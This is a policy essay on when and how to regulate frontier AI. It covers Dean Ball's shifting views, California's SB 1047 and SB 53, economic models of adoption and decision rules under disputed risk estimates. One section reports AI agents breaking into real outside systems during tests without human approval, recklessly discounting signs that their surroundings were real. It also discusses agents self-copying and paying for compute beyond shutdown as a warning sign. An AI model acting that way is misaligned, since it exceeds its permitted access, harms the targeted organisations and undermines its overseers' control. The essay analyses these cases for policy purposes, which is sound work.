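### Irreversible harms on both sides

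The usual argument is that people should avoid irreversible steps while they are still learning. A valley can't be restored after a dam has flooded it, so it is worth finding out whether the town needs the water before building the dam. Applied to extinction, this argument favors early regulation, because nobody would be left to use evidence that arrived afterward.

But laws can also be hard to undo. Dean Ball, the main staff writer of the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, bases his case against ambitious early rules mainly on this problem. "Regulation invites path dependency," he told Rob Wiblin in an interview for 80,000 Hours, recorded in September 2025. His example is open models. They may make it harder for a few giant companies to dominate everyone else, because anyone could run a powerful AI, and a safety law that drove them out would remove that protection. Ball adds that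 open models may turn out to be terrible, and that nobody yet knows enough to choose.

He also worries that other interests would take over a safety regulator. Once AI threatened teachers' jobs, for example, their unions would press the regulator to protect those jobs instead of preventing catastrophes. As evidence that professions behave like this, he cites laws in Nevada and Illinois that stop chatbots from providing mental health services. Those laws show political demand for such protection, but both states passed them without a frontier safety agency, so they don't show that having one would make protection easier to get.

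A legislature can reduce this kind of irreversibility by giving a law an expiry date. The Great American AI Act's suspension of state laws, for example, would lapse after three years. In the two-period example, if Congress could recover more than $2.5 billion of the $10 billion by repealing an unnecessary law, passing it now would be cheaper than waiting. But an expiry date can't undo deaths that occurred because a pause delayed a cure, or a lead that China took in the meantime. Either passing a pause or waiting can therefore cause irreversible losses, whereas with a duty to report accidents, nearly all such losses come from waiting.

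### Ball's 2024 case for waiting

A year earlier, Ball had made his best-known argument for waiting in *The Timing of AI Regulation*, a 2024 post on his newsletter Hyperdimensional that called California's SB 1047 premature. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophes, such as an attack that does $500 million of damage. He argued that if future models were dangerous, evidence would appear. It would lead to a law better tailored to the real risks, and would probably prompt action by the federal government, which he thought was better suited to the job than California. If no evidence appeared, the state would have avoided setting a precedent for regulating new technologies on speculation.

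Supporters of the bill replied that by the time the evidence came, it would be too late. Ball answered that this reply requires three beliefs:

1. Models will leap from being able to do little harm to being able to cause a catastrophe.
2. Those models will be uncontrolled, because their makers release them openly, because companies control them badly, or because a malicious group builds its own.
3. Governments will stay indifferent while all this happens, probably over 6 to 18 months.

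He found the first belief the most plausible, since a model that learns to help with cyberattacks might quickly find a valuable, badly defended target. He thought the second unlikely, because companies that keep their models closed can watch for misuse and cut off the user, and only a "jihadi" for open source would release a model that everyone knew could cause a catastrophe. He rejected the third most firmly, because the US government had taken extraordinary control of the economy within weeks during the pandemic and already had legal powers to seize AI companies' computers.

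The third step is the weakest part of this argument. Evidence can come too late even if governments aren't indifferent and AI capability doesn't leap suddenly, as long as lawmaking is slower than AI progress. Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* gives examples of experts who misjudged fast growth despite having the data. In early 2020, some epidemiologists dismissed Covid-19 because it was less common than flu, and for over a decade the International Energy Agency kept predicting that solar power would level off while the industry grew by about 25 percent a year.

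Ball's conclusion also doesn't follow just because the three beliefs are unlikely to all be true. Someone who gave them probabilities of 50, 40 and 25 percent, each assuming that the earlier ones are true, would put the chance of acting too late at 5 percent. That is unlikely, as Ball says, but it may still be too high if the result is a catastrophe.

Wiblin objected in the 80,000 Hours interview that the perfect moment to regulate never comes, because AI will keep changing. A state that passes a modest law early, he argued, can see how it works and improve it each year. Ball answered that democratic governments are supposed to react to problems, though he makes an exception for well-defined threats. Mathematicians are practically certain that powerful quantum computers could break today's encryption, so governments were right to prepare new standards in advance. Most questions about governing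 AI are not that well defined. If future models learn new skills by changing their own weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), they will need quite different rules from models that just read longer documents, and Ball didn't want to commit to either set of rules.

He also said that he wouldn't recommend a policy affecting millions of people on a forecast he was only 60 or 70 percent sure of. That standard is reasonable for a rule that would be harmful if the forecast were wrong, but strange for insurance. People buy fire insurance even when they are 99 percent sure they won't have a fire.

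### The veto and SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He agreed with the bill's supporters that the state shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he asked a group of experts for advice. The AI pioneer Fei-Fei Li and two others led the group's report, which came out in 2025. *California is trying to regulate its AI giants* quotes the report's warning that AI without proper safeguards could cause "potentially irreversible harms".

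By then Ball had changed his mind about the timing. Late amendments to SB 1047 had already made him more sympathetic to the bill. Then, on September 12, 2024, 17 days before the veto, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. After trying it, Ball concluded that superhuman coding or mathematics was well within sight. This was the evidence he had wanted to wait for, or at least enough of it to change his mind.

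Newsom signed the next bill, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) explains that the law makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and the results of their risk assessments, report major incidents to the government, and protect whistleblowers. The law also holds developers to their own commitments, but it provides no way to verify that they keep them. Newsom said that it "does a little, not enough".

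Ball told Wiblin that California had lost little by waiting, because no catastrophe had occurred that SB 1047 would have prevented. That was true, but one year without such a catastrophe is weak evidence that waiting was wise. A better argument in his favor is that SB 1047 made headlines around the world and divided people who might have agreed, while SB 53 passed with little controversy.

A 2025 essay in Lawfare, whose author is generally skeptical of AI regulation, finds it puzzling that writers agree AI could cause large disasters and that targeted rules are needed, but then oppose the actual bill. It gives Ball's opposition to SB 1047 as an example. His support for SB 53 is a fair answer to this criticism, though SB 53 requires much less than SB 1047.

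### What Ball wrote in 2026

In February 2026, Ball still opposed mandatory safety and security standards for frontier models "at this time". He wrote in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* that such standards seemed important, but that officials couldn't design good ones and would probably make safety worse by trying. But he now thought SB 53 needed independent checks. Within a day of OpenAI's first release under the law, a campaign group accused the company on X of breaking it, and no trusted body existed to settle the dispute. Ball compared this to Walmart publishing its accounts without anyone auditing them. He expected that within a year or two it would be time for private organizations, under federal oversight, to verify the companies' safety claims.

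Events in Washington then moved faster than he had proposed. At the start of June, Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary testing of frontier models. OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal law the next day, and a bipartisan draft bill appeared around the same time, according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026). Soon afterwards, the government cited national security in ordering Anthropic to cut off access to its model Fable 5, which had launched days earlier. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an op-ed in the Washington Examiner, notes that the government had shown almost none of its evidence and that Anthropic disputed the danger.

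This supports Ball's 2024 prediction that governments would not stay indifferent, but it gives much less support to his prediction that later rules would be better. In *What Should Be Done* (2026), he complained that the voluntary program had become a licensing system in practice, and that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a license. The delays were also expensive because, as Ball points out in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), companies recover much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that as late as October 13, the government still hadn't published its framework and outsiders didn't know which models it covered. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) instead complained that the June order, though sensible, was too weak because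 it wasn't mandatory.

According to SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary*, Ball proposed regulating companies instead of individual models. The federal government would turn the state transparency laws into a federal law and certify private auditors to check whether each company follows its own safety framework. This is the February proposal with a stronger role for government, and he no longer suggested waiting a year or two.

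By early September he was writing about the danger in much stronger terms. In *On the Loose*, he predicted that AI agents would soon pay for their own computing power and run in so many places that no one could switch them all off. He called this inevitable and wrote that "a genuine loss of control event is entirely possible if we do not act". He still thought human extinction unlikely. He also apologized for avoiding the subject. He wrote that in 2024 and 2025 anyone who acknowledged a serious AI risk was called a "doomer", and that he and many colleagues had shared their frankest views only in private.

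Ball had by then joined OpenAI, which hired him in June to lead a new policy team (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*). His preference for private auditors over government licensing suits his employer, but he held it before he took the job. He also wrote in his essay that rogue agents are inevitable, which is unlikely to please a company that sells agents.

So Ball changed his mind about how soon the danger would come and which rules the evidence already justified. He largely kept his principle that law should follow evidence and his distrust of detailed technical standards written by officials. His 2024 argument assumed that governments would use the time gained by waiting to prepare a better law, but events in 2026 weakened that assumption. More than two years after he made the argument, the United States had an unpublished licensing framework and no federal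 statute. In a Harvard lecture published as *The Silent Consensus* (2026), Ball himself expected governments to make much of their AI policy during one crisis after another.

### Economic models of learning

Economists have studied the related question of how fast society should adopt a technology while still learning about its harms. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, models a new technology that makes every industry that adopts it more productive but might turn out to be dangerous. Some industries in the model could not easily return to the old technology, so adoption should be gradual and speed up as people become more confident that the new one is safe. If a more powerful technology would do more damage, faster progress can be a reason to adopt it more slowly.

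Joshua Gans (not Li Gan, the economist whose models appear in earlier sections) reaches the opposite conclusion in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2025). The results differ because they rest on different assumptions about how people learn about harms. If people learn as time passes, slow adoption is better. If they learn only by using the technology, slow adoption also slows learning, so adopting faster can be better because it reveals problems sooner.

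Suppose a medical AI has a hidden fault that harms a patient in 1 percent of the hospitals using it each month. The chance of discovering the fault in the first month is about 10 percent with 10 hospitals and 63 percent with 100. If the regulator switches the system off as soon as a patient is harmed, the expected number of victims is about one either way, and the larger group gets more benefit from the AI in the meantime, which favors fast deployment. But if the regulator takes six months to respond, there will be about six more victims with 100 hospitals and fewer than one with 10. The advantage of fast deployment disappears when the response is slow or when the first harm cannot be undone.

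Gans's argument is therefore strong for ordinary faults, such as a tool that gives bad medical advice, and weak for extinction. It is also weaker if companies can find the danger in tests before release, because wide use is then not the only source of evidence. Acemoglu and Lensman's case for going slowly is weaker if knowledge comes only from use, or if everybody could easily switch back.

A regulator who doesn't know how people will learn about the dangers can look for a rule that does reasonably well in every case. According to Gan's summary, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) show that an adaptive speed limit, which changes as the regulator learns, gives the best worst-case guarantee. The reason to use this limit is protection against the worst case, so a regulator who was confident about how the evidence would appear could do better on average with a rule designed for that pattern. The limit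 can adapt only if someone in the government is able to learn, which takes expert staff and access to what the companies know.

In Gan's own model, a company puts all its computing power into safety research for a while, then resumes development. Its stock of chips keeps growing in the meantime, so a company that delays development by a year can advance at the original speed with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use much of the rest for safety. With Gan's central estimate of how productive safety research is, the cheapest plan that stays within both the risk cap and the allowed delay requires 7.5 months of safety research before development resumes, and costs customers 4.1 percent of the value of five years of AI services. This works only if what researchers learn from today's models also protects people from later, stronger ones.

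None of these models supports leaving frontier AI unregulated while Congress studies it. Learning first, in Gan's sense, means that capabilities stand still during the learning, but they will keep advancing without a law or an agreement among the companies. Anyone convinced by Acemoglu and Lensman has a reason to regulate early, because slow adoption requires government action.

### How long it takes to legislate

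If the danger is growing, the time a law takes to come into force affects whether Congress should wait, even if that time is the same whenever Congress starts. Suppose the two-period example had a third period and a law took one period to take effect. The first period would be unprotected whatever Congress did, and waiting would leave the second unprotected too. If stronger models had doubled the danger by the second period, the expected damage from waiting would be $12 billion, more than the $8 billion that Congress hopes to save.

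California's SB 53 took effect almost 16 months after the release of o1-preview, the model that changed Ball's mind. That was quick, but the legislature had already debated a similar bill, and SB 53 created no new regulator. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and couldn't enforce its duties for general-purpose models until August 2026. Even after Congress passes a bill, there may be a further wait. Hashim and colleagues report that most measures in one current federal draft would take 18 months to start.

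A regulator also needs expert staff. SmarterX's chief executive guesses that the United States has at most about 500 top AI researchers and that few of them would leave a company for a government job. Private auditors would also struggle to hire, because they would compete with frontier companies for the same experts.

Meanwhile, AI progress seems to be speeding up. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, used Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. If that pace continues, models will improve as much on such tasks during 16 months of lawmaking as they previously did in 32 months. The estimate covers one company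 and the kind of work that is easiest to measure, so progress on messier tasks may be slower.

The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), published five days later, goes much further. All its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow its development. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. If Congress started work on a law in January 2027 and moved as fast as California did, the law would take effect in spring 2028.

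These forecasts changed a lot in a short time, and they could change back. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast gave only even odds that such an AI researcher would arrive before 2029. The main evidence for the change is an estimate that AI is already accelerating one company's research, so it may overlap with METR's evidence. But even if the forecast dates have only a one in four chance of being right, there is a one in four chance that a law prompted by evidence in 2027 would miss the most dangerous period.

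Governments can act faster than this in an emergency, as Ball said in 2024 and as the order against Fable 5 showed. An emergency order can take a product off the market within days, but it doesn't provide trained auditors, and it isn't much use when the government doesn't know about a danger inside a company.

### Whether the 2026 break-ins are the evidence

Before deciding to keep waiting, the legislator should check whether the evidence she wants already exists. In 2024, Ball wanted a clearer demonstration that AI models could cause catastrophes. Since then, models from at least four companies have broken into real computer systems during tests.

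OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July without any human knowing or approving. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models attacked outside systems. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) judged the behavior misaligned because the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted signs that their surroundings were real. Meta and Google also confirmed break-ins by their models, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies* (2026).

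These cases settle part of the argument. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Conitzer (2026) calls it undeniable that AI now poses a significant risk to cybersecurity. The cases also weaken Ball's second step. When he considered in 2024 whether companies would control their closed models badly, he discussed only customers who misuse the models, not agents that escape from a company's own tests. Misuse has since become a problem too. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) mentions that a hacker used AI agents in October to break into more than a hundred company websites.

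The incidents provide much less evidence about extinction. Ball points out in *On the Loose* that OpenAI's agents didn't copy their weights to other computers or try to obtain replacement computing power, as they might have done if they had been trying to survive a shutdown. OpenAI could have shut them down. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases, and its models were hacking as the testers had asked, though in the wrong place. These incidents are alarming because they show poor judgement and weak containment, but they don't show a plan to seize control.

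Break-ins are also weak evidence about whether AI will rapidly improve itself, which is central to many of the worst scenarios. Conitzer finds less direct evidence of this self-improvement. He asked an ordinary commercial AI to train a language model from scratch. It did so smoothly after a single request, but the new model was far weaker than the AI that trained it. He adds that AI companies have much better models and far more computing power, so an outsider's experiment may reveal little about what they can do.

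The less likely the break-ins would have been if AI were fairly safe, the more they should raise a legislator's estimate of the risk. Suppose she started with a 5 percent chance of an extreme catastrophe. If she thinks such break-ins were 90 percent likely by now in a world headed for catastrophe and 45 percent likely otherwise, her estimate should rise to 9.5 percent. If she thinks they were 75 percent likely even in a safe world, because she already expected capable models to escape badly built test environments, it should rise only to 5.9 percent.

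For lesser catastrophes and modest rules, waiting has produced roughly the evidence Ball said it would. The incidents show a specific danger and point to specific measures, such as isolating tests properly and reporting failures. Further waiting may not produce much more evidence of this kind unless legislatures require companies to provide it, because governments don't always hear about incidents. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI did not report a May incident involving RubyGems, a service for sharing code, and hasn't said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. Uncertainty about what the EU's law covers may partly explain this. METR saw internal evidence of faster progress at Anthropic, but the company redacted most of what METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other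 developers speed up.

No test can conclusively prove the extreme risk, because only an actual permanent loss of control would do that. A legislator who wants to wait could still decide now which warning signs would be enough. One possible sign, based on Ball's account of what OpenAI's agents didn't do, is an agent copying itself to computers its developer doesn't control and paying to keep running there. He suspects that today's models may already be capable of this. If she is waiting for that sign, she should also ask what a law that takes effect 16 months later could do about it.

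## Choosing a decision rule when the probabilities are disputed

A legislator who decides against waiting still has to choose what to vote for. Informed estimates of the risk range from 0.38 to 25 percent, so if she multiplies losses by probabilities, her vote may depend on whose estimate she uses. Other decision rules need only a rough range of probabilities, or no probabilities at all.

### Four rules applied to three options

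Suppose she can vote for no law, for mandatory audits or for a pause, and AI will turn out to be either safe or dangerous. Dangerous AI causes a catastrophe with a loss of 1,000 units unless a law prevents it. Audits impose a loss of 2 units and prevent the catastrophe 40 percent of the time. A pause imposes a loss of 100 units and prevents it 90 percent of the time. The numbers are illustrative, and 40 percent is far more generous than the 5 percent in the earlier example of a year's delay. The last three columns take the chance that AI is dangerous from the estimates of the superforecasters, the AI authors and the safety leaders.

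| Option | Loss if AI is safe | Average loss if AI is dangerous | Expected loss at 0.38% | Expected loss at 5% | Expected loss at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No law | 0 | 1,000 | 3.8 | 50 | 250 |
| Audits | 2 | 602 | 4.3 | 32 | 152 |
| Pause | 100 | 200 | 100.4 | 105 | 125 |

Under the expected value rule, she picks the option with the lowest expected loss. She chooses no law if she believes the superforecasters, audits if she believes the AI authors, and a pause if she believes the safety leaders. Her choice switches from no law to audits at a probability of 0.5 percent, and from audits to a pause at 19.6 percent.

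Maximin means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A decision-maker using this rule compares only the losses if AI is dangerous and picks the pause, because its loss of 200 is smaller than 602 or 1,000.

Precaution limited by cost-effectiveness means acting against a serious threat without waiting for proof, but choosing the cheapest measure that gives the desired level of protection. A policymaker who wants at least a 40% chance of preventing the catastrophe should choose audits, while one who wants a 90% chance needs the pause. The rule excludes doing nothing, but the policymaker still has to choose the level of protection.

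A robust choice does acceptably well across the whole range of estimates. One way to measure robustness is by how much worse an option could be than the best one available. Passing no law could be 125 units worse if the safety leaders are right, and a pause could be about 97 units worse if the superforecasters are right. Audits are never more than 27 units worse, so the decision-maker picks them.

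Three of the four rules always favor audits over no law. The fourth, expected value, favors no law only when the chance of danger is below 0.5 percent, and then by at most 2 units. The rules disagree about the pause, so the choice of rule matters much more for drastic measures than for modest ones.

Legal Planet's *Uncertainty in the Age of Coronavirus* (2020) mentions a compromise called α-maximin, which weighs the best case against the worst according to how pessimistic the decision-maker is. But with only two possible outcomes, giving the worst case a weight of 10 percent leads to the same choice as giving it a probability of 10 percent. People who disagree about the probability are likely to disagree about the weight too.

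### Tokson's case for maximin

Tokson argues that when a new technology carries a nontrivial risk of catastrophe that nobody can quantify precisely, officials should choose the policy with the best worst-case outcome. For AI, he thinks this means meaningful regulation now, and he called California's SB 1047 a small step in the right direction. *Systemic Regulation of AI* (2024), which he wrote with Yonathan Arbel and Albert Lin, makes the argument at greater length and suggests that developers might need a license before building a new system. Tokson, Arbel and Lin think a large AI calamity is unlikely and extinction even less likely, but they favor caution because they can't rule either out.

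They offer several answers to the objection that caution would sacrifice AI's benefits. One is that many of the benefits come with harms, as when economic growth brings unemployment. This is true of some benefits but hardly of a cure for cancer. A better answer is that human life is already very valuable and people will go on inventing things without superhuman AI, so we have less to gain from a gamble than to lose. They add that later generations can always speed up, and that governments could relax the rules if they needed AI against an asteroid or a pandemic. Bostrom's main point, though, is that people who die during the delay won't benefit from speeding up later.

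They also answer that regulation need not be a ban. That makes regulation easier to accept, but maximin gives no reason to stop at audits if a pause has a better worst case.

Tokson's case for maximin requires the experts' estimates to be too unreliable for an expected-value calculation. But he also uses them as evidence that the danger is substantial, citing a survey in which most experts gave at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or its equivalent. (Only one of the 2023 survey's four wordings produced such a majority.) This weakens his case, because estimates reliable enough to show that the danger is substantial can also serve as a rough range in an expected-value calculation.

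Uncertainty can also be an argument against general rules. Howell argues in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* (2024) that regulation based on managing known risks can't prevent harms that nobody can foresee. On this view, some harm is inevitable while society learns, and rules should apply to specific uses of AI. Like Gans's case for learning through use, this argument fails if the harm is a permanent loss of control, because people could not act on what they learned.

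### Ignoring probability

The standard objection to maximin is that it ignores how likely the worst outcome is. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, imagines a drug that would probably save thousands of lives but has a 0.001 percent chance of a serious long-term fault that trials missed. Maximin would require the regulator to reject it. In the table, maximin favors the pause even if the chance of danger is one in a billion, and would still favor it if the loss from pausing were 500 units instead of 100.

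Maximin can also forbid both action and inaction. Phillips-Robins points out that research on new pathogens might cause a pandemic or help to stop one. AI, likewise, might destroy humanity or cure its worst diseases. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the same complaint about precaution in general, writing that trying to guard against every risk would rule out every possible step, "including no step at all".

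The table makes maximin look more decisive than it is, because the losses shown for dangerous AI are averages. Audits and pauses sometimes fail, and society then suffers the losses from the law as well as the catastrophe. The worst possible losses are therefore 1,000 units with no law, 1,002 with audits and 1,100 with a pause. Strictly applied, maximin favors having no law, the opposite of what Tokson wants. He could avoid this result by comparing average losses within the dangerous world, but he would then need to know how often each law works.

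Defenders of maximin usually apply it only to plausible threats. Phillips-Robins replies that officials can't say which threats are plausible enough without estimating probabilities, and might as well use those estimates in a cost-benefit analysis. He also doubts that a policymaker can avoid probabilities. Someone at a crosswalk has to cross or stay put, and either choice implies a judgment about the risk from traffic. Similarly, a legislator who votes for audits over both alternatives in the table is acting as though the chance of danger lies between 0.5 and 19.6 percent, but this doesn't tell her which option to choose.

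### Sunstein's conditions

Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, concludes that maximin is generally a bad rule for regulators because it is likely to reduce well-being. The article describes four situations in which it is attractive:

1. The worst cases are very bad and not improbable.
2. They are highly improbable, but so bad that preventing them is still worthwhile in terms of expected value.
3. Nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes.
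4. Very bad outcomes are more probable than usual because the distribution has "fat tails".

In the first two situations, ordinary cost-benefit analysis may justify preventing the worst case, so a legislator who accepts Hubinger's 10 percent estimate does not need maximin. The third situation provides the independent argument for maximin. Sunstein had earlier proposed an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for such cases in *Laws of Fear* (2005). But he warns that the third and fourth situations are hard when preventing the danger would be very expensive or would sacrifice very large gains, including the small chance of a technological "miracle". This warning applies to AI, whose supporters promise such miracles.

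The third condition probably doesn't fully apply to AI. People disagree widely about the probability, but hardly any informed person would defend exactly zero or 100 percent, and a rough range is sometimes enough. In the table, audits are the best choice whenever the chance of danger is between 1 and 15 percent, so anyone confident that it falls in that range doesn't need a more precise number.

### The Rio Declaration and a duty to regulate

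The best-known statement of the precautionary principle in international law is in the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development. Under the declaration, states facing threats of "serious or irreversible damage" may not cite scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" to protect the environment.

Druzin and colleagues base their case for a duty to regulate AI on this principle, which they think now extends beyond the environment. They note that treaties and courts have applied it to public health, and that a tribunal said in 2011 that states' duty of care covers activities with "plausible indications of potential risks". They compare AI with climate change in the early 1990s, when small island states said they couldn't wait for conclusive proof because "the proof, we fear, will kill us".

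The legal case is arguable but far from settled. A World Trade Organization panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognized precaution as a general principle of international law. Druzin and colleagues also describe a weaker reading, in which the principle permits states to act without conclusive proof but doesn't require them to. Under that reading, a government could use the principle to defend an AI law against a trade complaint but couldn't be forced to pass one because of it.

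The term "cost-effective" also limits the principle less than it might seem to. Druzin and colleagues stress the difference between cost-effectiveness and cost-benefit analysis. A cost-benefit analysis compares a protection's benefits with its cost, while cost-effectiveness requires only that a state pay no more than necessary for the protection. A state that had decided to prevent nine catastrophes in ten could therefore call a pause cost-effective, even if the pause's cost far exceeded its expected benefit.

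### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

Expected value can also produce absurd results. Blaise Pascal argued in the 17th century that believing in God is rational because even a tiny chance of infinite happiness outweighs any finite sacrifice. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same reasoning in the view that avoiding extinction should always be everyone's top priority because extinction would prevent all future lives.

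Pascal's mugging is a modern version of Pascal's wager that doesn't need an infinite payoff. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises to bring you a fortune tomorrow. You think the chance that he is telling the truth is only one in a billion, so he keeps raising the amount he promises until your expected gain exceeds what is in your wallet.

An estimate of several percent is too large for this objection to apply, but the effect of a single law may be small enough. If the ten-year risk is 4.7 percent, the law in the delay example lowers the risk by about 1 in 4,200 in a year. Under the superforecasters' estimate for the years to 2030, the reduction is about 1 in 160 million.

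A reduction of 1 in 4,200 is not unusually small for a safety rule, but most safety rules deal with many separate risks. If a rule lowered each American's separate risk of dying by 1 in 4,200, it would almost certainly save about 81,000 people. An AI law with the same average effect would have a 1 in 4,200 chance of saving everyone and would otherwise make no difference. Judged by expected value, the two rules are equally good. Someone could reasonably prefer the one that is nearly certain to save lives, but should then be equally hesitant about asteroid defenses, which are also unlikely to be needed in any given year.

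At 1 in 160 million, the case for the law starts to look like Pascal's mugging, because it depends almost entirely on the size of the loss. But a legislator can't simply ignore small probabilities. Phillips-Robins explains why with a series of choices. A program that is almost certain to save a million lives is better than one that is certain to save a single life. A third program with a slightly lower chance of saving far more lives seems better still. After enough such steps, the chance of success is tiny, and anyone who rejects the last program has to say which step was a mistake.

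As a safeguard, Phillips-Robins suggests being more suspicious of a calculation the larger its claimed benefit, and asking for a plausible case that doesn't depend on the numbers. For an AI law, that case could explain how the law would interrupt a particular path to disaster. Requiring auditors to check that companies isolate dangerous tests from the internet meets this standard fairly easily, because models have already escaped from badly isolated tests. A law fails to meet it if its sponsor can say only that the law might reduce extinction risk.

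### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman, while studying climate change, found that fat tails create a further problem for expected value. Fat tails make extreme events much more common than under a bell curve. Phillips-Robins illustrates this with American share prices. If their monthly changes from 1871 to 2021 had followed a bell curve, the biggest rise would have been about 16 percent, but it was 50.3 percent.

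In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) shows that fat tails can make the expected loss from a catastrophe infinite, a result he calls the "dismal theorem". Past data contain too few extreme events to show how widely outcomes can vary, so an analyst has to average over many possible degrees of variation. This produces a fat tail even if each possible distribution has a thin one. Economists also usually assume that further losses hurt more the poorer people become, without any limit. As the disasters considered get worse, the harm then grows faster than the probability falls, so the expected loss has no upper limit.

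Weitzman makes the answer finite by limiting the loss, using something like a value of a statistical life for civilization as a whole, so he doesn't conclude that society should spend everything on prevention. But nobody knows this value, and the answer depends heavily on it. One standard version of the model implies giving up 83 percent of consumption to remove a 0.5 percent risk if losing civilization is 1,000 times as bad as losing current consumption (valued at today's prices), but 33 percent if it is 100 times as bad.

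Nordhaus (2010) replies in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* that the theorem depends on special assumptions. In his simplified version, the probability of consumption near a very low level c is proportional to c^k, so a lower k means a fatter tail. The harm is proportional to c^(1−α), where a higher α means greater aversion to risk. The expected loss is finite if α is less than k + 2, so a fat tail alone does not make it infinite. For example, the loss is finite with k at 1.5 and α at 2.5, but infinite with k at 1 and α at 3.5.

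He also finds the assumption of unlimited harm unrealistic. It implies that society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of impact were 1 in 10 to the millionth power. He thinks people would sensibly accept some tiny risk of ruin if preventing it were ruinously expensive.

Nordhaus's most important point for regulation is that the theorem does not include policies. If nobody can stop the worst asteroids, they do not affect which defense to build. He agrees that analysts must take rare disasters seriously, but concludes that nobody has yet found a real case in which considering ever more extreme possibilities keeps changing the best policy.

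For human extinction from AI, Nordhaus's argument is stronger than Weitzman's. Extinction puts a limit on the loss, and the worst scenarios are no reason to pass a law that can't affect them. Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among a handful of possible nightmares, but he judged climate change more worrying, while admitting that this judgment might be little more than intuition. His warning applies better to catastrophes short of extinction. Nobody knows the maximum damage that escaped AI agents could do, and a few break-ins during tests give little indication of it.

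### Legitimacy

Dethier observes that Weitzman and Nordhaus disagree less about the evidence than about which possibilities should count in political decisions. Tokson disagrees on the same question with Narayanan and Kapoor, whose principle rules out restrictions based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They think explaining a policy matters most when it imposes a heavy burden that falls much more on some people than others. Their example is a restriction on open models, which would require the people who benefit from them to make a sacrifice because of a speculative future risk.

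Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. A pause fails this test. Audits that only prevent an extreme catastrophe also fail, because they cost 2 units and achieve nothing when AI is safe. Audits pass if they also prevent 3 units of ordinary damage, such as losses from break-ins. That gives lawmakers a good reason to look for measures with everyday benefits.

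A commenter on their essay asked whether policies shouldn't also be helpful on balance if the risk is high. Suppose the audits in the table prevent the catastrophe only 5 percent of the time, like the law in the earlier delay example. If the safety leaders are right, the expected loss is then about 240 units with audits and 125 with a pause. Audits could be up to 115 units worse than the best option and a pause at most 97, so robustness would favor the pause. A legislator who tests policies only against a negligible risk will choose policies that suit people who already believe the risk is negligible.

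The same principle could also count against AI companies, since reasonable people can reject the belief that AI is safe, and companies expose them to the danger without asking. *Systemic Regulation of AI* points out that governments already restrict nuclear reactors and research on deadly viruses to protect other people. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that the evidence for those dangers is much better, but that supports only the weaker principle mentioned earlier, that heavier restrictions need better evidence.

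### Who has to prove what

Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict AI. The strong version of precaution that Sunstein (2003) describes in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* is at the other extreme and puts the burden on whoever creates the potential risk.

Under maximin, an advocate of regulation only has to show that a catastrophe is plausible. Opponents must then show that it isn't, or that the law's worst case is even worse. Under expected value, neither side wins by default, because doing nothing also has expected harms. Advocates need an estimate of how much risk the law would remove, and opponents need an estimate of what it would cost. Under robustness, anyone who favors an option that does badly at one end of the range of estimates has to explain why that end doesn't matter. Supporters of a pause would have to discredit the superforecasters'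 estimate, and opponents of all regulation would have to discredit the safety leaders'. By Weitzman's argument, analysts should also explain why leaving out the worst outcomes doesn't change the result.

Druzin and colleagues would make AI developers prove that their products are safe before selling them. They cite a 1992 treaty under which states that wanted to keep the option of dumping radioactive waste in the North-East Atlantic had to report studies showing that it would be harmless. They concede that reversing the burden of proof lacks sufficient international support, and the International Court of Justice declined in 2010 to infer such a reversal from a precautionary approach. Their best argument is that the party creating a danger often has most of the information about it. That is a good reason to make companies disclose test results and accidents, but a weaker reason to make them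 prove that a model could never contribute to extinction. Nobody knows how to prove that, so the requirement would amount to a ban.

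## Matching the measure to the risk estimate

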